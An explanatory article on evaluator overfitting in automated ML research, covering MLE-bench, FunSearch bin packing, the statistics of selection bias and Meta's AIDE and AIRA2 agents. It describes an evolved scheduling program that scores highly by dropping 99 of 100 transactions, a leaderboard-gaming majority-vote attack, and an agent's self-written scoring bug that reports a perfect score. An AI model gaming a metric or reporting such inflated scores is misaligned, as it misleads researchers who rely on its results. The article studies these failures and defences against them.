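# Overfitting to the evaluator in machine-learning research tasks with exact but partial scores

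## Exact scores that only stand in for the research goal

Overfitting to the evaluator happens when an automated search raises the score that a program gives its work without getting closer to what the researcher wanted. In the older, narrower sense used in machine learning, overfitting means that a model picks up accidental features of its training data and then does worse on new data. The same problem can arise when choosing between models. Suppose an AI system builds a hundred models, scores them all on the same thousand labelled rows, and submits the one with the highest score. Although no model trained on those rows, the chosen model may have scored highest partly because of quirks in them.

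The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate solution and returns its score. An evaluator instance is one case used for scoring, such as a labelled row of data or a list of items to pack. Overfitting to these instances is a problem even when the evaluator has no bugs and its arithmetic is exact, because the researcher usually wants a solution that works on new cases. For example, they may want a model that works on next year's patients, or a packing rule for a warehouse that hasn't opened yet.

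### Kaggle competitions as a test for agents

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions online. An organiser publishes data with the answers attached, withholds the answers for a further batch, and fixes a metric in advance. Entrants submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a test for AI agents built from 75 finished competitions. Agents here are language models that write and run code over many steps without human help. The OpenAI team started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The tasks they kept include predicting taxi fares in New York and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

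Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition closes. The team therefore split the public training data again, in most cases setting aside 10% as a new test set, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the new test set as on the old one. A grading script applies the competition's own metric to the agent's file of predictions and finds where that score would have ranked among the human entrants. The medal cut-off depends on the number of teams. The top 10% earn at least bronze in competitions with a thousand teams or more, as do the top 40% in competitions with fewer than a hundred. The benchmark's main result is the medal rate, the share of runs that earn bronze or better.

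People also overfit to evaluators. Kaggle's public leaderboard shows entrants their scores while a competition is open, and its private leaderboard determines the final ranking using different data. Chan and colleagues took their cut-offs from the private leaderboards because they had found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones.

An agent in MLE-bench has 24 hours per competition. It can check whether its file has a valid format, but the checker returns no score, so the agent has to judge its progress on rows it sets aside from the training data. The best agent of 2024 earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions. Agents have improved a lot since then. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours on a subset of 30 competitions, where 0 is the bottom of the human leaderboard and 100 is the top. But the competitions still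 leave out part of the work of research. Kaggle's organisers have already cleaned the data and picked the metric, and Chan and colleagues concede that in real AI research, working those out is part of the problem.

### Packing rules that a language model writes

Bin packing is the problem of putting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal size as possible. In the online version, each item must go into a bin before the next one appears. A standard rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it and opens a new bin only when no open bin has room.

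Suppose bins hold 150 and five items arrive in the order 100, 60, 45, 50, 45. The 100 goes into bin A and leaves 50 free. The 60 doesn't fit in A, so it opens bin B and leaves 90 free. The 45 would fit in either bin, but BestFit puts it in A, the fuller one, which leaves 5 free. The 50 goes into B and leaves 40 free. The last 45 fits in neither bin, so it opens bin C. BestFit has used three bins, while the items add up to 300 and so need at least two. Excess bins, the percentage by which the bin count exceeds this lower bound, are 50%.

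A rule that puts each item into the emptiest open bin with room does better on this list. The first 45 joins the 60 in B, the 50 fills A exactly, and the last 45 fills B exactly, so the rule uses two bins with no excess. Anyone who scored the two rules on this list alone would reject BestFit. If the third and fourth items are swapped, making the order 100, 60, 50, 45, 45, the bin count is still correct, but BestFit needs only two bins and the emptiest-bin rule needs three.

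Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to write such rules. Their system, FunSearch, keeps most of the packing program fixed and has the language model write only a priority function. This function takes the size of the arriving item and the free space in each bin and returns one number per bin. The fixed code then puts the item in the bin with the highest number. The search started from BestFit, a priority function that gives higher numbers to bins with less free space.

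In each round, an evaluator runs the new functions on a fixed collection of item lists and combines each function's results into one score, for example by averaging. It discards functions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid packing, and a database stores the rest with their scores. FunSearch builds the next prompt from two stored functions, favoring high scores and short code, and places the lower scorer first. Below them it adds the heading of a third function, and the language model fills in the body. The database holds several separate populations of functions. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the half whose best functions score lowest and restarts each from a top scorer in a surviving population. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

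*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that the best rule for one family of lists was found by a search on only 20 lists. Each had 120 items, with whole-number sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and needed about 50 bins of capacity 150. On OR1, a public collection of the same kind, Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured 5.81% excess bins for BestFit and 5.30% for the evolved rule, relative to a lower bound somewhat tighter than total size divided by capacity. Half a percentage point of 50 bins is a quarter of a bin per list, so across 20 lists the two rules differ by about five bins in a thousand.

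### Partially verifiable tasks

A partially verifiable task is one whose score a program computes exactly, although the score captures only part of the real goal. Kaggle competitions and online bin packing are examples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch on the cap set problem, where the score captures the whole goal. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three add up to zero (counting modulo 3), and mathematicians want the largest one. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it, but this doesn't weaken the result, because the evaluator checked the condition and counted the vectors. If a bin-packing rule were the best of 140 runs, part of its lead might be luck with the lists of items used to test it.

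*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks on eight levels by how hard they are to pass without being right. Formal proof is at the top. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, either accepts a proof or rejects it, but it cannot settle whether the formal statement expresses the intended informal claim. Executable tests and held-out data are one level down. They are objective and hard to fake, but "a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism". On this view, a high Kaggle score certifies the predictions but doesn't show how the agent arrived at them.

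The weakest kind of score comes from a language model, often the same one that produced the work. Ding and colleagues list known biases of such judges, including biases toward long answers and toward their own output, so the score is doubtful regardless of what it stands for. Many research tasks have no exact score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts 100 research tasks into 30 that have a computable target and 70 that end in a qualitative finding, where an agent gets no signal from its environment about whether it is getting closer.

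Partially verifiable tasks are attractive because a search can run a million repeatable checks on them, each taking little compute. The value of those checks depends on how closely they track the research goal. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes the final check in many real problems as only a "shadow" of the objective that matters, so the verifier has to rely on a measurable proxy. One of its examples is a fitness measurement from laboratory screening, which stands in for outcomes that computation alone can't observe.

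### The search loop and its data

In FunSearch and the stronger Kaggle agents, a language model proposes a candidate (a program, a model or a rule), the evaluator scores it, and the system keeps the better candidates and uses their code as material for the next proposal. The score therefore measures a candidate and also determines how many later candidates are likely to build on it.

AIRA2, the Kaggle agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built, ranks the N candidates found so far from best (r = 1) to worst (r = N) and picks a parent with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where T controls how greedy the search is. With three candidates and T = 1, the chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With T = 1/2, they become 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. A candidate that ranks first through luck has the same chance of being picked as one that ranks first on merit, so an error in one program's score also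 affects which programs the search builds on.

The search set contains the instances whose scores guide the loop. Some setups also have a selection set, which is used only to pick the final candidate after the search ends. The test set is used in neither step and provides the final score. Before the search begins, AIRA2 randomly splits the labelled data into 80% for training models, 10% for the search and 10% for selection, and it keeps the benchmark's own test set separate. The agents that write the code see only their score on the search set, never the answers.

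Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe earlier systems that let agents report their own scores and used the same validation set to guide the search and choose the final submission. The validation-test gap is the score on the search or selection instances minus the score on the test set. Some papers, including theirs, call it the generalization gap.

### Two gaps and the question of the goal

Let S be a candidate's score on the search set, F its average score on fresh instances from the same source, and D its average score on instances from the conditions in which people will use it. Higher scores are better. Then

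S − D = (S − F) + (F − D).

The equation is useful because its two brackets have different causes and call for different remedies. S − F is the adaptivity gap, the part of the score that comes from repeated choices on the same instances and disappears on new ones. F − D is the distribution gap, the change in score from moving to instances with a different source or different properties. The split goes back to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image collections. They added a third term for sampling error, because test sets are finite. With 10,000 images, that error is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

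In a hypothetical example, the goal of a search is to find a program that detects cancer in tissue images. All the images so far come from one hospital, but the program will be used at a second hospital with a different scanner.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| S: accuracy on the search set | 94% | 92% |
| F: accuracy on fresh images, first hospital | 91% | 91% |
| D: accuracy on images from the second hospital | 84% | 88% |
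| Adaptivity gap, S − F | 3 points | 1 point |
| Distribution gap, F − D | 7 points | 3 points |

A search that keeps the program with the highest S keeps A. A hidden test set from the first hospital lowers the estimate of A's accuracy from 94% to 91%, but gives no reason to prefer either program. Only images from the second hospital show that B is better by four points. The hidden test set also has to be fairly large. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 91% is nearly two points, so an adaptivity gap of three points would barely be detectable.

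Someone with only S and D for candidate A would see a ten-point loss but couldn't tell how much of it came from each gap. Recht and colleagues were in roughly this position. They copied the original image-collection procedure as closely as they could, but they couldn't be sure that the new images came from the same distribution as the old ones, and they saw no clear way to separate the two gaps for a single model.

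MLE-bench measures F well but gives very little information about D. Chan and colleagues included only competitions whose training and test data come from the same distribution, because otherwise they could not have made new splits from the public data. Partial exceptions include a fashion-recommendation task whose test set is the last week of transactions. In the FunSearch packing experiment, OR1 serves as the set of fresh instances from the same source. Three further collections, OR2 to OR4, change the conditions mildly by having more items per list.

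Even a perfect measurement of D only measures the metric, and no way of dividing the data can show whether the metric is what the researcher wants. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. One of its tasks asks for schedules for three workloads of 100 transactions each, and schedules that finish sooner score higher. The evaluator checks that no transaction is repeated, but not that every transaction is included. One search strategy's best program scheduled every transaction and scored 4,386. A program from another strategy scored 21,277 by scheduling one transaction from each workload and dropping the other 99. The second program is useless, but fresh workloads would not expose it, because the same trick works on any workload. S, F and D would all be high, and both gaps would be close to zero.

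The scheduling score lacks what psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines this as the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes it from reliability, which contamination and gaming damage, and suggests that using many benchmarks for the same ability can compensate for the faults of each. That may work for an ability as broad as mathematical reasoning, but a research task usually has only one evaluator, so there are no other scores to average with. For the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues conclude that a sound evaluator would have to check coverage.

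## Why the best of many candidates scores higher than it should

In the hospital example, candidate A beat candidate B by two points on the search set but did no better on fresh images from the same hospital. A short calculation shows how large a lead can come from luck alone.

### How much luck the winner carries

A candidate's measured score is its true score plus noise, S = F + e, where F is again the average score on fresh instances from the same source. If the choice of candidate doesn't depend on the search set, e averages zero. For a classifier with true accuracy p, scored on n rows, the standard deviation of e (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 rows and a true accuracy of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000) = 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points.

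Now let a search score k candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and keep the top one. Its score is 80% plus the largest of k noise terms, and the largest of several draws is above zero on average. To see how far above, treat the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and call the largest term M. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ k exp(λ²σ²/2).

Because the exponential function curves upward, Jensen's inequality gives exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)]. The right side is at most k exp(λ²σ²/2), because exp(λM) is one of k positive terms and can't exceed their sum, and each term has mean exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k).

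The upper bound √(2 ln k) is somewhat too high unless k is very large. For 100 independent candidates, it gives 3.03 standard errors, while the exact average is 2.51, or 2.2 points here. The best of 100 models that all get 80% of cases right will therefore typically score about 82.2%.

Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same rows, so their noise isn't independent. If the noise terms have correlation ρ, each one splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own, e = √ρ·c + √(1 − ρ)·u. The shared part c moves every score up or down together. It has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the candidate's own part inflates the winner, so the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 0.32, and 2.2 points become 0.7. (For models with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that any two are both right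 or both wrong on about 97% of rows.)

| Candidates scored | Average largest noise term, in standard errors | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

The inflation depends more on the number of rows than on the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by about half, while going from 2,000 rows to 500 doubles it.

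Candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracies are normally distributed across candidates with standard deviation τ, and errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is τ²/(τ² + σ²). Early in a search, τ might be three points and the real share 92%. Late in the search, when the candidates are small edits of one another and τ has dropped to 0.3 points, the share is about 10%. Correlated errors also raise the share, because comparing candidates cancels the noise they have in common. With a correlation of 0.9, the late-search share rises to about half.

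Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, documents this effect from inside a Kaggle competition on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. The public leaderboard scored only 103 images, and Kooklan compared how individual changes affected that score with how they affected the score on the 206 private images. Ignoring the true shape of the pixels had a large effect on both, worsening the error score by 0.029 on the public images and 0.037 on the private ones. But of 20 small corrections made late in the competition, 9 changed the private score in the same direction as the public one, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

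### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

The calculation so far assumes that someone fixed all k candidates before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the standard guarantee for that case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy of one fixed candidate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k candidates is off by that much is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

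Pr(some candidate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 2,000 rows, ε is 4.6 points for 100 candidates and 6.6 points for a million. The error grows only as √(log k / n), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method of estimating the scores can improve on that rate in general.

A search like FunSearch breaks the assumption that the candidates were fixed before scoring. Its fiftieth candidate depends on how the first 49 scored, and therefore on the rows used to score it. The union bound still works if it covers every candidate the search could have produced. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts these candidates. An accuracy on n rows can take n + 1 values, and each may lead to a different next candidate, so there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates by round k. The logarithm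 of that number is roughly k ln n, compared with ln k for a fixed list. For 2,000 rows and 100 rounds, the guaranteed margin of error is 43 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

Blum and Hardt construct a way to inflate a score without learning anything about the task, which shows that the danger is real and that the weak guarantee is not just the result of a weak proof. In their construction, the hidden answers are n labels, each 0 or 1, and the evaluator returns the share of labels that a submission gets right.

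1. Submit k lists of random guesses and record their scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each row, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score varies around that with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The lists that survive step 2 therefore beat chance on these particular rows by about 0.4/√n on average. Each is a very weak hint about every label, and a majority vote over many independent hints is a stronger one. The vote's advantage over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n).

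An attacker can submit random lists of yes/no labels, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 2,000 rows and 100 random lists, the vote scores about 55%, while the best single list would score about 53%. With 1,000 lists, the vote scores about 65% and the best single list about 54%. On fresh rows, they would all score about 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a competition that had 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 labels and at chance level on the other 8,000. The attack worked even though scores were rounded to five decimal places, as on Kaggle.

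The attack needs very little adaptivity, because all k random lists can be prepared before the first score arrives and only the final vote uses the scores. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) proves that, in general, an attacker gains at most logarithmic factors by adapting the earlier submissions as well. Combining the models that scored best on the search set is a common last step in machine learning, and Mania and colleagues note that it closely resembles the attack. Unlike the random lists, real models contain information about the labels, so most of the improvement from combining them may be real.

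### What happened on Kaggle and in hyperparameter searches

Public leaderboards would be worthless after a few thousand submissions if practice were close to the worst case. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), using 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Entrants could adapt only to their public scores, and Kaggle normally splits the test rows between the public and private leaderboards at random, so the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptivity gap.

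Roelofs and colleagues plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy in the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, so submissions that improved in public also improved in private. They then looked only at the top 10% by public score, where a selection effect should be strongest. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, two showed visible deviations of about one point, and only one of those was in the direction overfitting would produce.

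Five competitions had clearly larger average gaps, but each had an unusual test set. In one, the split between public and private rows wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 test rows from only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 rows. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. The 86 competitions scored by other metrics had similar results, though without error bars.

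Their most sensitive test found some evidence of overfitting. For each submission, they computed how often a random division of its mistakes would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected in most of the competitions they examined closely. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect from mild overfitting. Correlated models could also produce some of this pattern, because the test treats submissions as if each had its own random split.

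The size of the test sets explains part of the good result. The accuracy competition with the most submissions received 35,247 and scored them on 249,344 public rows. The standard error is then at most 0.1 points, so even the best of 35,247 equally good, independent submissions would score only about 0.4 points too high. With the same number of rows and submissions, and two classes, the majority-vote attack would gain about 8 points. The Kaggle data therefore show that entrants came nowhere near the worst case for adaptive search. They are weaker evidence about simple selection, because its effect should have been almost invisible with so many rows.

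Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied automated searches over hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its learning rate or the depth of its decision trees. They argue that a gap between validation and test scores is unavoidable and often harmless, since the search uses validation scores only to rank settings. They ask instead whether the search dropped a setting that had a lower test error. The search's current favorite is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current favorite minus the lowest test error of any favorite up to that point. It appears to be worse on smaller datasets.

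To make runs comparable, relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement in test error that any favorite achieved over the starting setting. Suppose the starting setting has a test error of 20%, a later favorite reaches 16%, and the final one has 17%. The search has lost one of a possible four percentage points, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. If the final favorite had a test error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the user would have been better off not searching.

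Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to seven published collections of search runs. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and about 10% had a value above 1, which they call severe. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no favorite improved on the starting setting by more than a thousandth, because the ratio is unstable there. Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half the runs showed some and over 15% were severe.

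An analysis of 14,400 random searches, with 500 settings each, suggests that noise is the main cause of overtuning. Increasing the data from 500 rows to 5,000 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, cut them by more than a third compared with a single split. The odds rose with the length of the search but then levelled off, roughly as a logarithmic selection effect would suggest. Flexible models were at greater risk. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model.

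Adaptive search wasn't clearly worse than random search. Schneider and colleagues also examined two Bayesian optimizers, which fit a model to earlier scores and use it to choose the next setting. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search but by a smaller amount, and one found settings with better test scores. This may be because the fitted model smooths out some of the noise in individual scores. Schneider and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues, which covers 64 datasets and separates the gap caused by picking the winner from the gap caused by the optimizer adapting to its scores. Larger validation sets reduced the first gap, but the second could persist and grew with the number of iterations.

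### Why searches overfit less than they could

One explanation is that real candidates are alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This is partly because many images are easy, and all 66 models classified the same 27.8% correctly. By the ordinary union bound, 50,000 test images are enough to test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before any score is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the similarity raises that number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about how errors coincide raises it to 100 million.

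Agreement of 85% corresponds here to a correlation between errors of only about 0.6, calculated for models of equal accuracy as (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). A correlation of 0.6 removes a little over a third of the selection effect, while 0.9 would remove two thirds. Mania and colleagues also looked at an automated search over neural network designs, where 20 random candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. The candidates' high accuracy alone explains most of that agreement, and the correlation is again about 0.6.

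The worst-case inflation also shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer in a two-class problem, but leaves 999 options when there are 1,000 classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m classes, n test examples and k submissions, the inflation is at most on the order of √(k/(mn)), up to logarithmic factors and as long as k is below about n/m. Acharya and Suresh found an efficient attack that reaches this limit. The number of submissions an attacker needs for a given gain therefore grows in proportion to m.

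This protection is weaker against someone who already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet using a standard model's scores for each category. For every image, the attack chose only between the model's top two categories, which reduces a 1,000-class problem to nearly a two-class one. Their best attack gained about three points with 5,000 submissions. They consider such attacks too sophisticated for a well-meaning researcher to carry out by accident.

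The third explanation depends on how much information it takes to describe the winning candidate. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine a referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. If b bits are enough to tell this referee how to reproduce a model, then the model is one of at most 2^b possibilities that were fixed before the test set existed. By the union bound over those possibilities, the gap between measured and true error is at most on the order of √(b/n) for a test set of n examples, however many models researchers tried. Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an image classifier with a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 images. It took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted, which gives an upper bound on the true error of between 7.4% and 9.5%.

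Results from recent AI agents fit this account so far. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and saw only a validation score for each attempt. Validation and held-out performance stayed close on all eight tasks over up to several hundred iterations, and prompts of 32 to 64 tokens were usually enough for a fresh agent to match the result. However, most of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, so selection alone would have had little effect.

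These explanations don't apply equally well to searches with thousands of trials. More trials don't change the number of classes in a task, but many research tasks have only two, and an automated search may find by trial and error the kind of attack that a person would have to design. The explanation based on similarity should still apply fairly well while a search edits its own best programs, but it weakens when the system deliberately keeps its candidates diverse, as FunSearch does with its separate populations.

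Of the protections against overfitting, short descriptions are the most likely to be lost in a long program search. A person who tries a few dozen ideas ends up with a recipe made mostly of standard parts. A long program search can keep adding special cases and adjusting constants whenever the score rises, and each of those choices carries information about the search set into the candidate. Even Kooklan, working by hand, chose six of the eight groups of settings in the final ultrasound entry partly or wholly from public scores. Twenty constants with three digits each amount to about 200 bits. The description-length bound then limits the resulting error to about 4 points with 50,000 rows, but only to about 19 points with 2,000. FunSearch's preference for short programs helps counter this, although a short program can still contain a constant that works only on the search set.

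## The gap between validation and test scores in agents that enter Kaggle competitions

An agent in MLE-bench has to estimate for itself how good each of its programs is. In 2025, researchers at Meta found that errors in these estimates caused agents to miss roughly ten medals per hundred runs. A second Meta team has since argued that most of this loss came from unreliable scoring rather than from overfitting in the usual sense.

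### One run, from first draft to submission

AIDE, the agent behind the best MLE-bench result of 2024, has a simple design. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it inside AIRA-dojo, their framework for running and comparing such agents. A run has five steps.

1. A language model reads the competition's description and drafts several solutions from scratch. Each draft is a short plan followed by a script that trains a model, estimates its score and writes predictions for the test rows.
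2. AIDE runs the script, which estimates its score by five-fold cross-validation. It cuts the labelled data into five parts, trains on four of them, scores the result on the fifth, repeats this for each part and averages the five scores.
3. A second language model reads the script's printed output and extracts the score.
4. If the script crashed, the first model tries to repair it. Otherwise AIDE takes the script with the highest validation score so far and asks the model for exactly one measurable change, such as a new feature or a different training schedule.
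5. When time runs out, AIDE submits the predictions of the script with the highest validation score.

Each candidate therefore includes its own evaluator, newly written by a language model. Suppose a run ends with three good programs, and a bronze medal requires 85.5% accuracy on the test set.

| Program | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| B | 85.7% | 85.6% |
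| C | 85.1% | 85.3% |

AIDE submits program A and misses the medal, although it had already written a program that would have earned one.

### Search policies and operators

Toledo and colleagues investigated which parts of such an agent limit its performance. They separated the search policy, which picks the program to work on next, from the operators, the prompts that turn one program into another. AIDE uses a greedy policy that always works on the current best program. The alternatives were an evolutionary policy and Monte Carlo tree search.

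The evolutionary policy keeps a population of fixed size, picks parents with probability proportional to their validation scores, and replaces the weakest members with the offspring. It can also merge two programs into one. Monte Carlo tree search arranges the programs in a tree, with each program below the one it came from. It starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch v with the highest value of

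Q(v) + c√(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where Q(v) is the average score found in that branch, N(v) is the number of visits to it, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search explores. Scores run from 0 for the worst program so far to 1 for the best. With c = 0.25 and ten visits to the parent, a branch with an average of 0.6 and one visit gets 0.98, while a branch with an average of 0.8 and eight visits gets 0.93. The search therefore tries the less explored branch.

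The team also wrote new operators, with prompts designed to elicit simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones later, show the model only the most relevant earlier attempts, and encourage longer reasoning. The main tests used the 22 least complex MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per run. Changing the search policy made almost no difference with AIDE's own operators. The new operators raised the greedy agent's medal rate from about 40% to 45.5%, and tree search with the same operators reached 47.7%.

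### What a perfect final choice would have gained

Toledo and colleagues then measured how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores. In one condition, an oracle that could see the test scores picked the final submission from the programs an ordinary run had produced, which is equivalent to submitting program B in the example. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, whereas better operators and search policies together had added only about eight points.

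In a second condition, test scores guided the search as well as the final choice of program. Compared with ordinary runs, medal rates rose by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, 15 for the greedy agent with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE, which is also greedy. Using test scores only for the final choice produced the full gain for tree search and the evolutionary agent, and more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents. Most of the loss in ordinary runs therefore came from submitting the wrong program rather than from the search. The greedy agents may have lost more during the search because they build on whichever program has the highest single score. Tree search averages the scores in a branch, so one lucky result has less influence.

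These gains overstate what any real selection method could achieve. The oracle picks the program with the highest test score, and the benchmark grades it on that same score, so the oracle benefits from luck on the test set. By the earlier selection-bias calculation, an oracle choosing among 100 equally good programs on 2,000 test rows could gain about two accuracy points without any overfitting. On a crowded leaderboard, two points can decide a medal. The same caution applies to the finding that the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores earned about ten points more than the top one. This shows that good programs ranked near the top, but a real selection method would still have to identify them without test scores.

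### Longer runs

Searching for longer may not help if the validation scores are misleading. Toledo and colleagues extended the runs to 90 hours and did ten per competition. AIDE's medal rate levelled off, the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined, and tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising throughout, and the gap between apparent and actual medal rates widened. The team attributes this to overfitting and calls it a fundamental limit on longer searches.

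Ordinary noise can explain the widening gap, but it doesn't easily explain a decline in test performance. Part of the top-scoring program's measured lead is usually real, so a longer search should still find better programs on average, even though their measured scores rise faster than their true ones.

Rare, very large scoring errors can instead make test performance fall as the search gets longer, even if the agent keeps writing better programs. Suppose one program in 200 has a scoring bug that makes it look perfect. The chance that at least one such program has appeared is 39% after 100 programs and 78% after 300. Once it appears, it stays at the top and becomes the final submission, however bad its predictions are.

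Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Entrants in the competition had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, with a tie as the third possible outcome. The metric is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a perfect score. The agent's script stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned zero for any predictions. If a program gives each true outcome a probability of 0.3, its log loss should be 1.20, but the script would report 0.

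New validation data would not have exposed this bug, because the fault was in the scoring code. A greedy search would have kept the program as its best candidate indefinitely. An evaluator outside the agent's control would have caught the bug immediately.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

AIRA2 is the second Meta team's successor to AIRA-dojo, and several people worked on both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed its scoring system, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, to remove errors like this one and to test whether agents really overfit. The system uses the same 80/10/10 split into training, search and selection sets for every program and every repeat of the experiment.

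When an agent finishes a program, a central controller runs it in a container, an isolated copy of the software environment with its own GPU. The controller returns only the search score, so the agent doesn't see the answers. AIRA2 doesn't retrain the winning program on the full data, so its submissions are trained on 20% fewer rows than competing agents may use.

The team ran AIRA2 on 30 competitions (5 of low complexity, 20 medium and 5 high), with three 72-hour runs per competition, usually on eight GPUs. The main measure was percentile rank, which is 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1) for an agent that would have placed R-th among N entries. Unlike the medal rate, it also reflects progress far from the medal cut-offs. The comparisons below use the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the ranks are lower than the 81.5 AIRA2 reached with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

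| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU, with the protocol | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, with the protocol, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Without the protocol, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in AIDE. With eight GPUs, they then did no better at 24 hours than with one GPU and reliable scores. Over the next two days, their mean rank fell by half a point, while their medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Performance stagnated rather than clearly declined, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe it as doing both.

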